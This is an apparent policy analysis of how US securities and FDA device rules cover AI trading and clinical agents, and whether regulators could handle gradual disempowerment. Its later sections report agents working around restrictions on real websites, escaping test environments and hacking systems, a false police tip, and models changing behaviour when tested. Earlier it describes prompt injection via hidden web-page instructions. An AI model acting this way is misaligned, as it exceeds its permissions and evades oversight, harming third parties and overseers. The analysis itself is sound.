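When a broker sends an agent's order to an exchange, the Market Access Rule's limits and the price bands for individual stocks apply just as they would if the customer had typed the order. If an agent misread its instructions and tried to buy $100 million of shares, the order would fail several checks, and the separate account wouldn't have enough money to cover it.

These controls do not test whether a strategy is sensible, and they are poor at catching many small orders in the same direction. If 150,000 agents each bought $100 of shares in the same small company after the same news, the combined $15 million could raise the price sharply. Each order would be far below its customer's limit. A price band might pause trading in the shares, but only after the price had moved.

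No regulator examines the agent before it trades, which is also true of professional trading algorithms in the United States. But FINRA expects firms to test the algorithms they use. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' outside agents. That leaves testing to the AI company, which may not have built the model for trading, and to the customer, who probably can't do it.

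A customer can disconnect an agent with one tap, but this works only if the customer is paying attention. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the in-house agent before its release, allows automated tasks to run as often as once a minute, so a tester who slept for eight hours could miss 480 runs. Switching the agent off does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ.

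### What the records would show

If an agent lost a customer's money or disrupted a share's price, the Consolidated Audit Trail would contain the orders and a code for the customer, but not the customer's instructions or what the agent had read before it acted.

Robinhood promises that its support staff can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. This is credible for the in-house agent, because the employee contract provides for Robinhood to log every prompt, answer and action. It is harder to see how staff could do this for an outside agent, because the customer talks to it on the AI company's systems and Robinhood may receive only the resulting commands. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator might have to get records from both the broker and the AI company and match them, much as SEC staff had to combine separate audit trails after the Flash Crash.

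### Who is the broker, and who is the adviser

Robinhood's terms explicitly make the customer responsible for every trade an agent places, according to LexBlog's legal analysis *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Those terms may well decide who bears a loss in a dispute between the customer and Robinhood, but they can't release Robinhood from its legal duties as a broker. US securities law voids contract terms that waive compliance with it.

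The dispute is therefore about which duties apply. Regulation Best Interest requires a US broker to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when recommending an investment. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows an agent is in much the same position as one who asked the internet or a friend. If Robinhood is right, the agent's choices are not Robinhood's recommendations and the rule does not apply to them.

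The comparison is reasonable for an outside agent, because the customer chose it and wrote its instructions, and a broker does not become an adviser when a customer acts on a newspaper article. It is weaker for the in-house agent, because Robinhood selects the models on offer, supplies the tools and data, and sells the result as part of its app. Unlike a friend, the in-house agent can also place the order.

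It is just as unclear whether the AI company is an investment adviser. In general, US law treats a business as one if it is paid to advise others about securities. Most people who subscribe to a general chatbot aren't paying mainly for that advice. But an agent that reads a customer's balances and picks a portfolio for them does something close to an adviser's job. If neither company counts as the adviser, a customer can receive personal investment advice that no one has a legal duty to make suitable.

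Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, requires placing orders with the intent to cancel them. An agent can place and cancel orders, but a customer who asked it to make money and then left it unsupervised had no such intent. Robinhood's employee contract makes the user fully responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". That clause could help Robinhood recover money from the user, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

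### Questions from Congress and advice from FINRA

On 23 June 2026 seven House Democrats, led by Bill Foster, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about agent trading, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Foster (2026). They asked for answers by 31 July. Several of the questions concern the same gaps:

- whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses an outside agent
- when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser
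- whether the SEC had approved any of these services or given them legal relief
- whether agents trained on similar data might trade as a herd
- whether Congress needs to give the SEC new powers.

The members also asked about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a web page about a tiny company could contain invisible instructions to buy its shares. FINRA already reports that criminals use stolen logins to push up the prices of small stocks, and prompt injection could let them do the same without a stolen login. The separate account would cap each victim's loss, but it would not protect other investors who bought at the inflated price.

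The letter encouraged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on predictive analytics, which the agency withdrew in 2025. Because that proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, it would have done little about errors by an agent without such conflicts.

SEC examiners plan to look at "super intelligence threats" over the coming year, along with fee conflicts and complex products, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). A broker can't learn from a list of examination topics whether an agent's trade counts as the broker's own recommendation.

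FINRA has moved faster, though only with advice. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The next month it asked member firms how they were using agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). In its newest report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA warns that agents can drift beyond their intended task, that their invented facts can compound, and that firms may be unable to audit what the agents did. It suggests that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs and make clear who has authority to shut an agent down.

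FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and changing accounts. Robinhood, a FINRA member, sells customers a way to let their agents trade. This does not necessarily conflict with FINRA's suggestions, which seem to be mainly about agents that firms use in their own work. But the risks FINRA describes do not depend on who owns the agent, and a brokerage firm has more staff to watch one than a private customer does.

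Robinhood launched the service for shares only and planned to add options, cryptocurrencies, event contracts and futures. Futures trading would fall under the CFTC, which still has no register of automated trading firms.

### How the FDA might judge a clinical agent

An AI agent might read a patient's hospital record, recognise a possible stroke and prepare an order for a clot-dissolving drug. Under the FDA's current reading of the law, this agent is a device because it supports an urgent decision. The company would need authorisation before selling it, probably through De Novo or premarket approval, since a product like this is unlikely to have a predicate.

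No company appears to have done so. After the FDA's August paper, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 considers how the agency might review such products. It describes a grid with one axis for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the first axis. The examples in the first two rows below are the FDA's, and the other two adapt the FDA's comparison of antibiotics with stroke treatment.

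| How independently the software acts | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing anyone | A score for the risk of future heart trouble |
| Gives information that directs an action | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | A stroke agent that prepares the order for a clot-dissolving drug, which a doctor approves |
| Acts alone | A throat agent that prescribes antibiotics after a test has confirmed strep |

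The throat agent is at the far end of the first axis but fairly low on the second, since most of its mistakes would be mild. An overlooked allergy could be dangerous, though. The stroke agent has a doctor to check it but is near the top of the second axis, because bleeding causes some strokes and a clot-dissolving drug can make that bleeding fatal. The doctor may also have only minutes to decide.

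The FDA considers the stroke treatment riskier when both products are equally supervised. The grid doesn't establish which product needs more evidence when the milder one is also more independent. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not match regions of the grid to levels of scrutiny or to the existing device classes. The FDA's paper also leaves open whether developers' software is a device at all, which is the most important question for many of them.

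Device rules are harder to apply to a product that holds a conversation. A chatbot might begin with general facts about headaches and, ten messages later, tell a patient to stop taking a medicine. The FDA is considering whether to test such products over whole, realistic conversations. It also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes an answer less directive.

### Examining software like a doctor

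The FDA is considering a competency test modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The first part, benchmarking, would use standard tests to measure the finished product's medical knowledge, reasoning, safe behaviour and communication. An agent would also have to show that it can plan and carry out a multi-step task safely, because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task correctly only about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

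The second part would confirm that the product works in practice. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several options. A company could test the product on records of past patients, or run it in "shadow" mode, where it works on live cases but its answers do not affect care. Riskier products might need a prospective clinical study. Independent organisations could run some of the tests, which would address a common criticism of change control plans, that the company judges its own updates.

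Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the two parts are essentially the testing that device makers already do, under new names. Lenz's more basic objection is that the paper does not explain how to specify what a product should do when it is software whose answers vary. A company needs that specification before anyone can decide what counts as passing.

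The comparison with doctors also has a limit. Unlike a doctor who has passed an examination, a device built on someone else's model might be a different product a week later, because the model's developer can update it.

### Watching the product after sale

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and checking whether performance declines.

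This trade-off seems reasonable because no test before sale can cover everything users might type into an open-ended product, and a long trial might be of little use if the model changes before it ends. Sampling real cases would also avoid the main weakness of the FDA's adverse-event reports, because reviewers would look at cases nobody had complained about.

The argument against the trade is that monitoring after sale has been the FDA's weakest tool for AI devices, and the agency would be giving up part of its strongest tool to rely on it. If the FDA approved products on the promise of monitoring that then came late or not at all, patients would be less protected than they are now. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the new controls after sale may need new legal powers. The agency also has not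 decided who would do the work, and asks how to divide it among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies.

Many of these devices would run on foundation models, large general-purpose models that other companies build on. The FDA suggests a voluntary master file, through which the developer would give the agency confidential information about its model and let device makers refer to it in their applications. A device maker could then rely on information that the developer won't share with it directly. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

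Because the file is voluntary, a developer that earns little from medicine might not bother with it. The device maker would then need a contract or a technical check to find out when the model had changed. A predetermined change control plan might cover some updates, but the device maker can hardly plan for changes that another company has not announced.

The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra oversight because they act in multiple steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. It proposes no separate rules for agents and notes that some healthcare agents may not be medical devices.

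### A paper without a policy

The ideas in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not binding. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, does not change policy, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out these ideas.

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, and they offered competing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Lawyers for the industry also draw different lessons from the paper. Crowell & Moring advise companies that consider their AI tools exempt to check again, since the FDA may look at what a product does more than at its label. Arnold & Porter stress that policy on decision-support software has not changed.

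Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years and compares the paper with the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices. Final guidance came 5 years and 8 months after that 2019 paper. At the same pace, final guidance on generative AI would arrive in April 2032, though one precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. The FDA could authorise individual products much sooner. It approved its first change control plans in 2020, before it had guidance or a specific law on them.

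### The same cases under European rules

The EU's trading rules would leave a similar gap around a customer's agent. The testing and kill-switch duties in RTS 6 fall on investment firms, and a private customer is not one. An agent that checks a price once a minute would also fall outside the EU's definition of high-frequency trading, because its message rate is far below the threshold. An agent supplied by the broker would be harder to treat as solely the customer's responsibility. The UK inherited much of this law from the EU.

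For clinical agents, the EU's Rule 11 already resembles one axis of the FDA's grid because it classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. The stroke agent would probably be in Class III. Rule 11 does not explicitly raise the class when software acts more independently. The AI Act would add a duty of human oversight, if the European Commission's proposed changes leave it in force for medical devices.

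### Where the old rules work and where they fail

| Step | Customer's trading agent | Clinical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The broker is regulated, but the AI company may not be | Covered if it directs or takes urgent decisions; doubtful if sold for information or paperwork |
| Checks before use | Automatic limits on each order, none on the agent | FDA review of the product |
| Halts | Price bands and a disconnect button | No automatic halt; the hospital can switch it off and the maker can recall it |
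| Records | Every order, but not always the reasons for it | Mostly failures that someone noticed and reported |
| Responsibility | Losses fall on the customer by contract; intent is hard to prove | Selling without the required review is illegal whatever the motive |

Existing rules control the trading agent best when it sends an order. They are weakest when it decides what to buy, because no company has clearly accepted an adviser's duties for that decision. Rules on orders would not stop an agent from slowly losing money through poor choices, because each order would be valid.

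Device rules control a clinical agent best before its first sale, if its maker presents it as a medical product. A maker can avoid that review by selling a similar tool as a source of information or a note-writing assistant, and the FDA may not learn that doctors have begun to follow its suggestions. A reviewed agent could also get worse after an update to its underlying model. For now, the FDA would depend on the device maker to notice the change or on a doctor to report the harm.

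## Whether the record carries over to gradual risks from AI agents

Order limits can stop an agent's absurd trade, and FDA review can keep a bad clinical agent off the market. Neither does much about harm that builds up through millions of ordinary decisions. A pessimist could turn the regulators' record into an argument that nobody will deal with such harm in time:

1. Financial and medical-device regulators acted when people could see a harm, trace it to a cause and place it inside one regulated field.
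2. Gradual harm from AI agents will mostly lack these features.
3. The institutions that oversee agents will behave much like those two regulators.
4. Gradual harm from agents will therefore escape regulation, at least until it is very hard to reverse.

### How gradual harm could become permanent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of such harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the police. A government that treats its people very badly therefore eventually damages itself. The researchers think this dependence on people may matter more than open steering, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

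AI could remove the need for people to work and make decisions. Firms that let agents make decisions quickly and cheaply would gain an advantage over firms that keep people in charge, so cautious firms would have to follow or shrink. Wages would fall as a share of income, and households would have less influence over what the economy produces. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which have less reason to listen to citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

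One institution's attempt to correct another could backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it repairs household finances but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Economic growth could be strong throughout, so the usual statistics would look healthy. Kulveit and colleagues expect legal limits on AI's role to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

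Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a less steady path, called "accumulative" risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an illustrative accumulative scenario set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have reduced public trust and destabilised markets. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, and governments are too weak and divided to restore order.

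The difference matters for regulators that learn from accidents. The path Kasirzadeh describes includes many smaller failures, any of which might prompt a rule, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe may involve no accident at all.

### Whether regulators need a visible, traceable harm

The record mostly supports the claim that regulators respond faster to visible harm. The Flash Crash led to a binding rule within weeks, while errors in pulse oximeters still have not led to one. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC proposed before the crash, is an exception.

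Regulators don't always need to know what caused a harm before they act. The SEC approved trading pauses months before its staff explained the crash, and some remedies for gradual harm could work the same way. For example, requiring a person to approve every purchase above a certain size would limit agents' influence without anyone having to prove what the agents had done wrong. To impose penalties, however, an authority has to show who broke which rule.

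Regulators have the worst record on harm that crosses fields. Nearly forty years after the 1987 crash exposed the problem, the SEC and the CFTC still divide oversight of closely linked markets, even though they often deal with the same firms. If agents gradually changed hiring, purchasing and lending, the effects would fall to agencies that have far less in common than the SEC and the CFTC do.

### Whether gradual harm from agents would stay hidden

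Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, imagine a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long run. The agent reads applications, holds interviews, makes the final choice and later analyses how the new staff performed. If the agent is slightly biased, it may judge its own mistakes by the same biased standard. The worst effects might appear only when someone compares hiring across many companies.

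*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about gradual loss of control, which has no single responsible agent and no defining event. Much of the work of managing it would therefore have to happen downstream, in how society uses AI and meets the needs of people who lose their jobs.

But a harm that is invisible in each transaction may be obvious in the total. Suppose small suppliers win 40% of companies' orders, and agents' slight preference for large suppliers reduces that share by one percentage point a year. No single buyer would notice, but business statistics could show the share at 35% after five years. The statistics alone would not show whether agents caused the drop, because large suppliers might have become cheaper. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that use agents with similar companies that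 don't, so they would need to know which companies use them.

Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to get this information: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in a transaction, real-time monitoring of agents, and logs of what they do. Kulveit and colleagues would also track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. With such records, a regulator could study gradual harm from agents by asking companies for data they already held, much as the UK's FCA did when it studied the race for speed.

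The second premise is therefore partly a prediction about what governments will choose to measure. But measurement may not be enough, since the FDA responded slowly to the oximeter problem even though it was well documented.

### Slow adoption and institutions that adapt

The best-known opposing view is that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to cope. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its largest effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and changing how organisations work, which is the slowest of the three. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

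Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. They think even very capable systems will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because of regulation such as the FDA's. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, though the results implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They give the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash as an example of institutions adapting.

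Robinhood's agent accounts fit this view fairly well. Customers opened 150,000 of them in four months, which is fast growth but only about one account for every 200 customers. Epic's sepsis model fits it badly, because hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model without FDA review, even though Narayanan and Kapoor cite its failure to show why complex software spreads slowly in high-stakes work. The circuit breakers are also weak evidence about gradual harm, because they were a response to a sudden crash.

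In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their approach to diffuse risks. They don't claim to know what AI's social effects will be, and they acknowledge that harm from chatbots that flatter users surprised most observers. They therefore argue that policymakers should prepare to react quickly instead of relying on predictions. They also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

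Narayanan and Kapoor expect rigid institutions to delay the adoption of AI, and give the example of US air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology. But slow adoption protects the public only if regulation moves faster, and an institution too rigid to adopt new tools may be just as slow to write new rules. Regulation has been slow before, as with the SEC's order database, which took 14 years.

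Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the pessimistic accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow or reverse the harm, such as political movements against AI. This criticism is reasonable but a little overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect competition to displace those who resist and AI-assisted policing to weaken protest. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

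### Licensed gateways

Another reply to the pessimist applies however fast agents are adopted. Regulators don't have to find or understand every agent, because an agent cannot trade shares on an exchange without a broker and generally cannot get a patient a prescription drug without a clinician. Regulators can hold the broker or clinician responsible for any trade or prescription that goes through them.

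The Market Access Rule already works this way, since it controls trading firms through their brokers. In medicine, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation as overlapping safeguards against doctors handing their decisions to a chatbot. It also cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

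| What the agent does | Licensed gateway | What the gateway can stop | Gradual harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades shares | Broker | An order above the customer's limit | Many agents slowly crowding into the same shares |
| Suggests treatment | Doctor or hospital | A dangerous prescription | Doctors losing the habit of checking |
| Chooses suppliers | Usually none | Nothing | Small suppliers going out of business |
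| Fills in public web forms | None | Nothing | Officials spending more and more time on false reports |

Gateways work best for stopping an action that is wrong by itself. They detect patterns poorly because each one handles only part of what an agent does. Chan and colleagues note that the provider of a tool or service knows only about an agent's dealings with that service. For example, a broker would see an agent's trades but not the loan it had arranged elsewhere to pay for them.

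A firm that acts as a gateway may also not want to interfere. Robinhood, for example, disclaims any duty to supervise the outside agents that its customers connect. Regulators could impose such a duty, which would strengthen the gateway argument in finance but not in purchasing or hiring, where a business needs no comparable licence to let an agent make decisions.

### Where the analogy breaks

The pessimist's third premise, that whoever oversees agents will behave like the SEC and the FDA, may not hold because those agencies regulate activities with fairly clear boundaries. A general-purpose agent may both give financial advice and draft contracts, and Chan and colleagues point out that different agencies traditionally regulate such services. The company that built the underlying model may be neither a broker nor a device maker, in which case neither the SEC nor the FDA supervises it directly.

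In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered whether a government could approve advanced AI models as it approves drugs. They found several areas of poor fit. The product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and may spread from one user to others, and many companies share in building and running a system. Unlike a pill, which is the same in every pharmacy, an agent behaves differently depending on the tools and instructions its user supplies. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject the idea outright and thought better testing and experience with other forms of AI regulation could help.

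Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI and gave the FDA's oversight of AI devices the top mark for accountability. But most of those devices do one narrow task that a reviewer can assess. When a company keeps a simple program secret, a regulator can order the company to disclose how it works. Disclosure helps much less if a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost warns that six cases can't show whether oversight weakens because systems become more capable or because the institutions were weak to begin with.

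Changes to AI models can also spread further than changes to trading programs. A trading firm could alter its program overnight, but that affected one firm's orders. An update to a widely used model could change how agents behave in hospitals, banks and purchasing departments on the same day.

Finally, both regulators had licensing power before the new technology arrived. The SEC registered brokers and exchanges, and the FDA could refuse to approve a device. Both had inspectors, and companies were used to asking them for permission. Congress has passed no comparable law for general-purpose AI, so a new regulator would probably start more slowly than the SEC or the FDA did. But Congress could define the new regulator's powers with agents in mind instead of stretching a definition written for physical devices.

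### Agents that acted on other people's websites

In 2026, institutions had to respond to AI agents acting outside any regulated sector. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

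In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. According to The Business Times and Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". No broker or hospital stood between the agent and the website, so the gateway argument does not apply here.

The European Union responded through a law that applies across sectors. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

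The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Whether it applies may depend largely on whether an agent that broke out of a test still counts as being in one. If the lawyers are right, the Act might not cover a model at the stage when its maker knows least about it.

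These incidents are evidence that institutions can act outside established sectors, but they are weaker evidence about gradual harm. Each was a separate event with a date and an identifiable developer, and the companies disclosed them. If an agent slowly changed how a country's businesses choose suppliers, its developer would have no comparably clear event to report.

### Three bills in Congress

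The incidents also increased pressure for new US law, as visible accidents did in finance. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition cited that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts in its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

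By early December there were three serious bills on advanced AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they would require:

- **FRONTIER Act.** The version introduced in July set requirements by the size of the developer and included independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.
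- **MONITOR Act.** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

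Any of the three would partly fill the gap between sectors, because the new regulator's authority would cover the model wherever people used it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering the Philadelphia case, since the police were a third party and the false tip was unintended. MONITOR would give the regulator a licensing power like the FDA's, though approval before release might come too late for incidents during testing.

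Gradual harm is harder for all three to address. Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions, so a model could pass its evaluation and still contribute to the drift. A supplier that lost business because agents slightly preferred its competitors would also struggle to use the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, because it would have to show which unintended action had harmed it. Incident reports would not help much if the harm built up without a distinct incident to report.

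A Commerce Department regulator could still become useful if it also collected data on how companies use agents. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole system. The long separation of the SEC and the CFTC suggests agencies won't share enough information unless Congress requires it.

Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

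### Predictions that could settle the dispute

The two sides agree about some of what happens next. Both can expect rules after dramatic accidents, so another law passed after another incident would not show which is right. They disagree about the following:

| | Gradual disempowerment | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Firms that keep it lose business, so even careful firms drop it | People stay in control, and more of their work consists of supervising AI |
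| High-stakes work | Competition wears down professional and legal caution | New AI methods arrive years or decades after their invention |
| Measured slow harms | Remedies fail or come too late | Institutions adapt while use is still limited |

The gateway argument also predicts that agents will do less gradual harm in finance and medicine than in purchasing or hiring. If researchers found no difference after several years, licences would look much less useful against this kind of harm. Jedlička's account predicts sharp reversals, such as a country adopting agents widely and then banning them from some kinds of work.

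Robinhood's in-house agents offer a small early test of the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would look like that pressure if most customers soon turned off the setting that makes them approve each trade, and rival brokers dropped their own approval requirements to keep up. It would be stronger evidence if hospitals stopped requiring a doctor's approval for the same reason, because retail customers mostly risk their own money.
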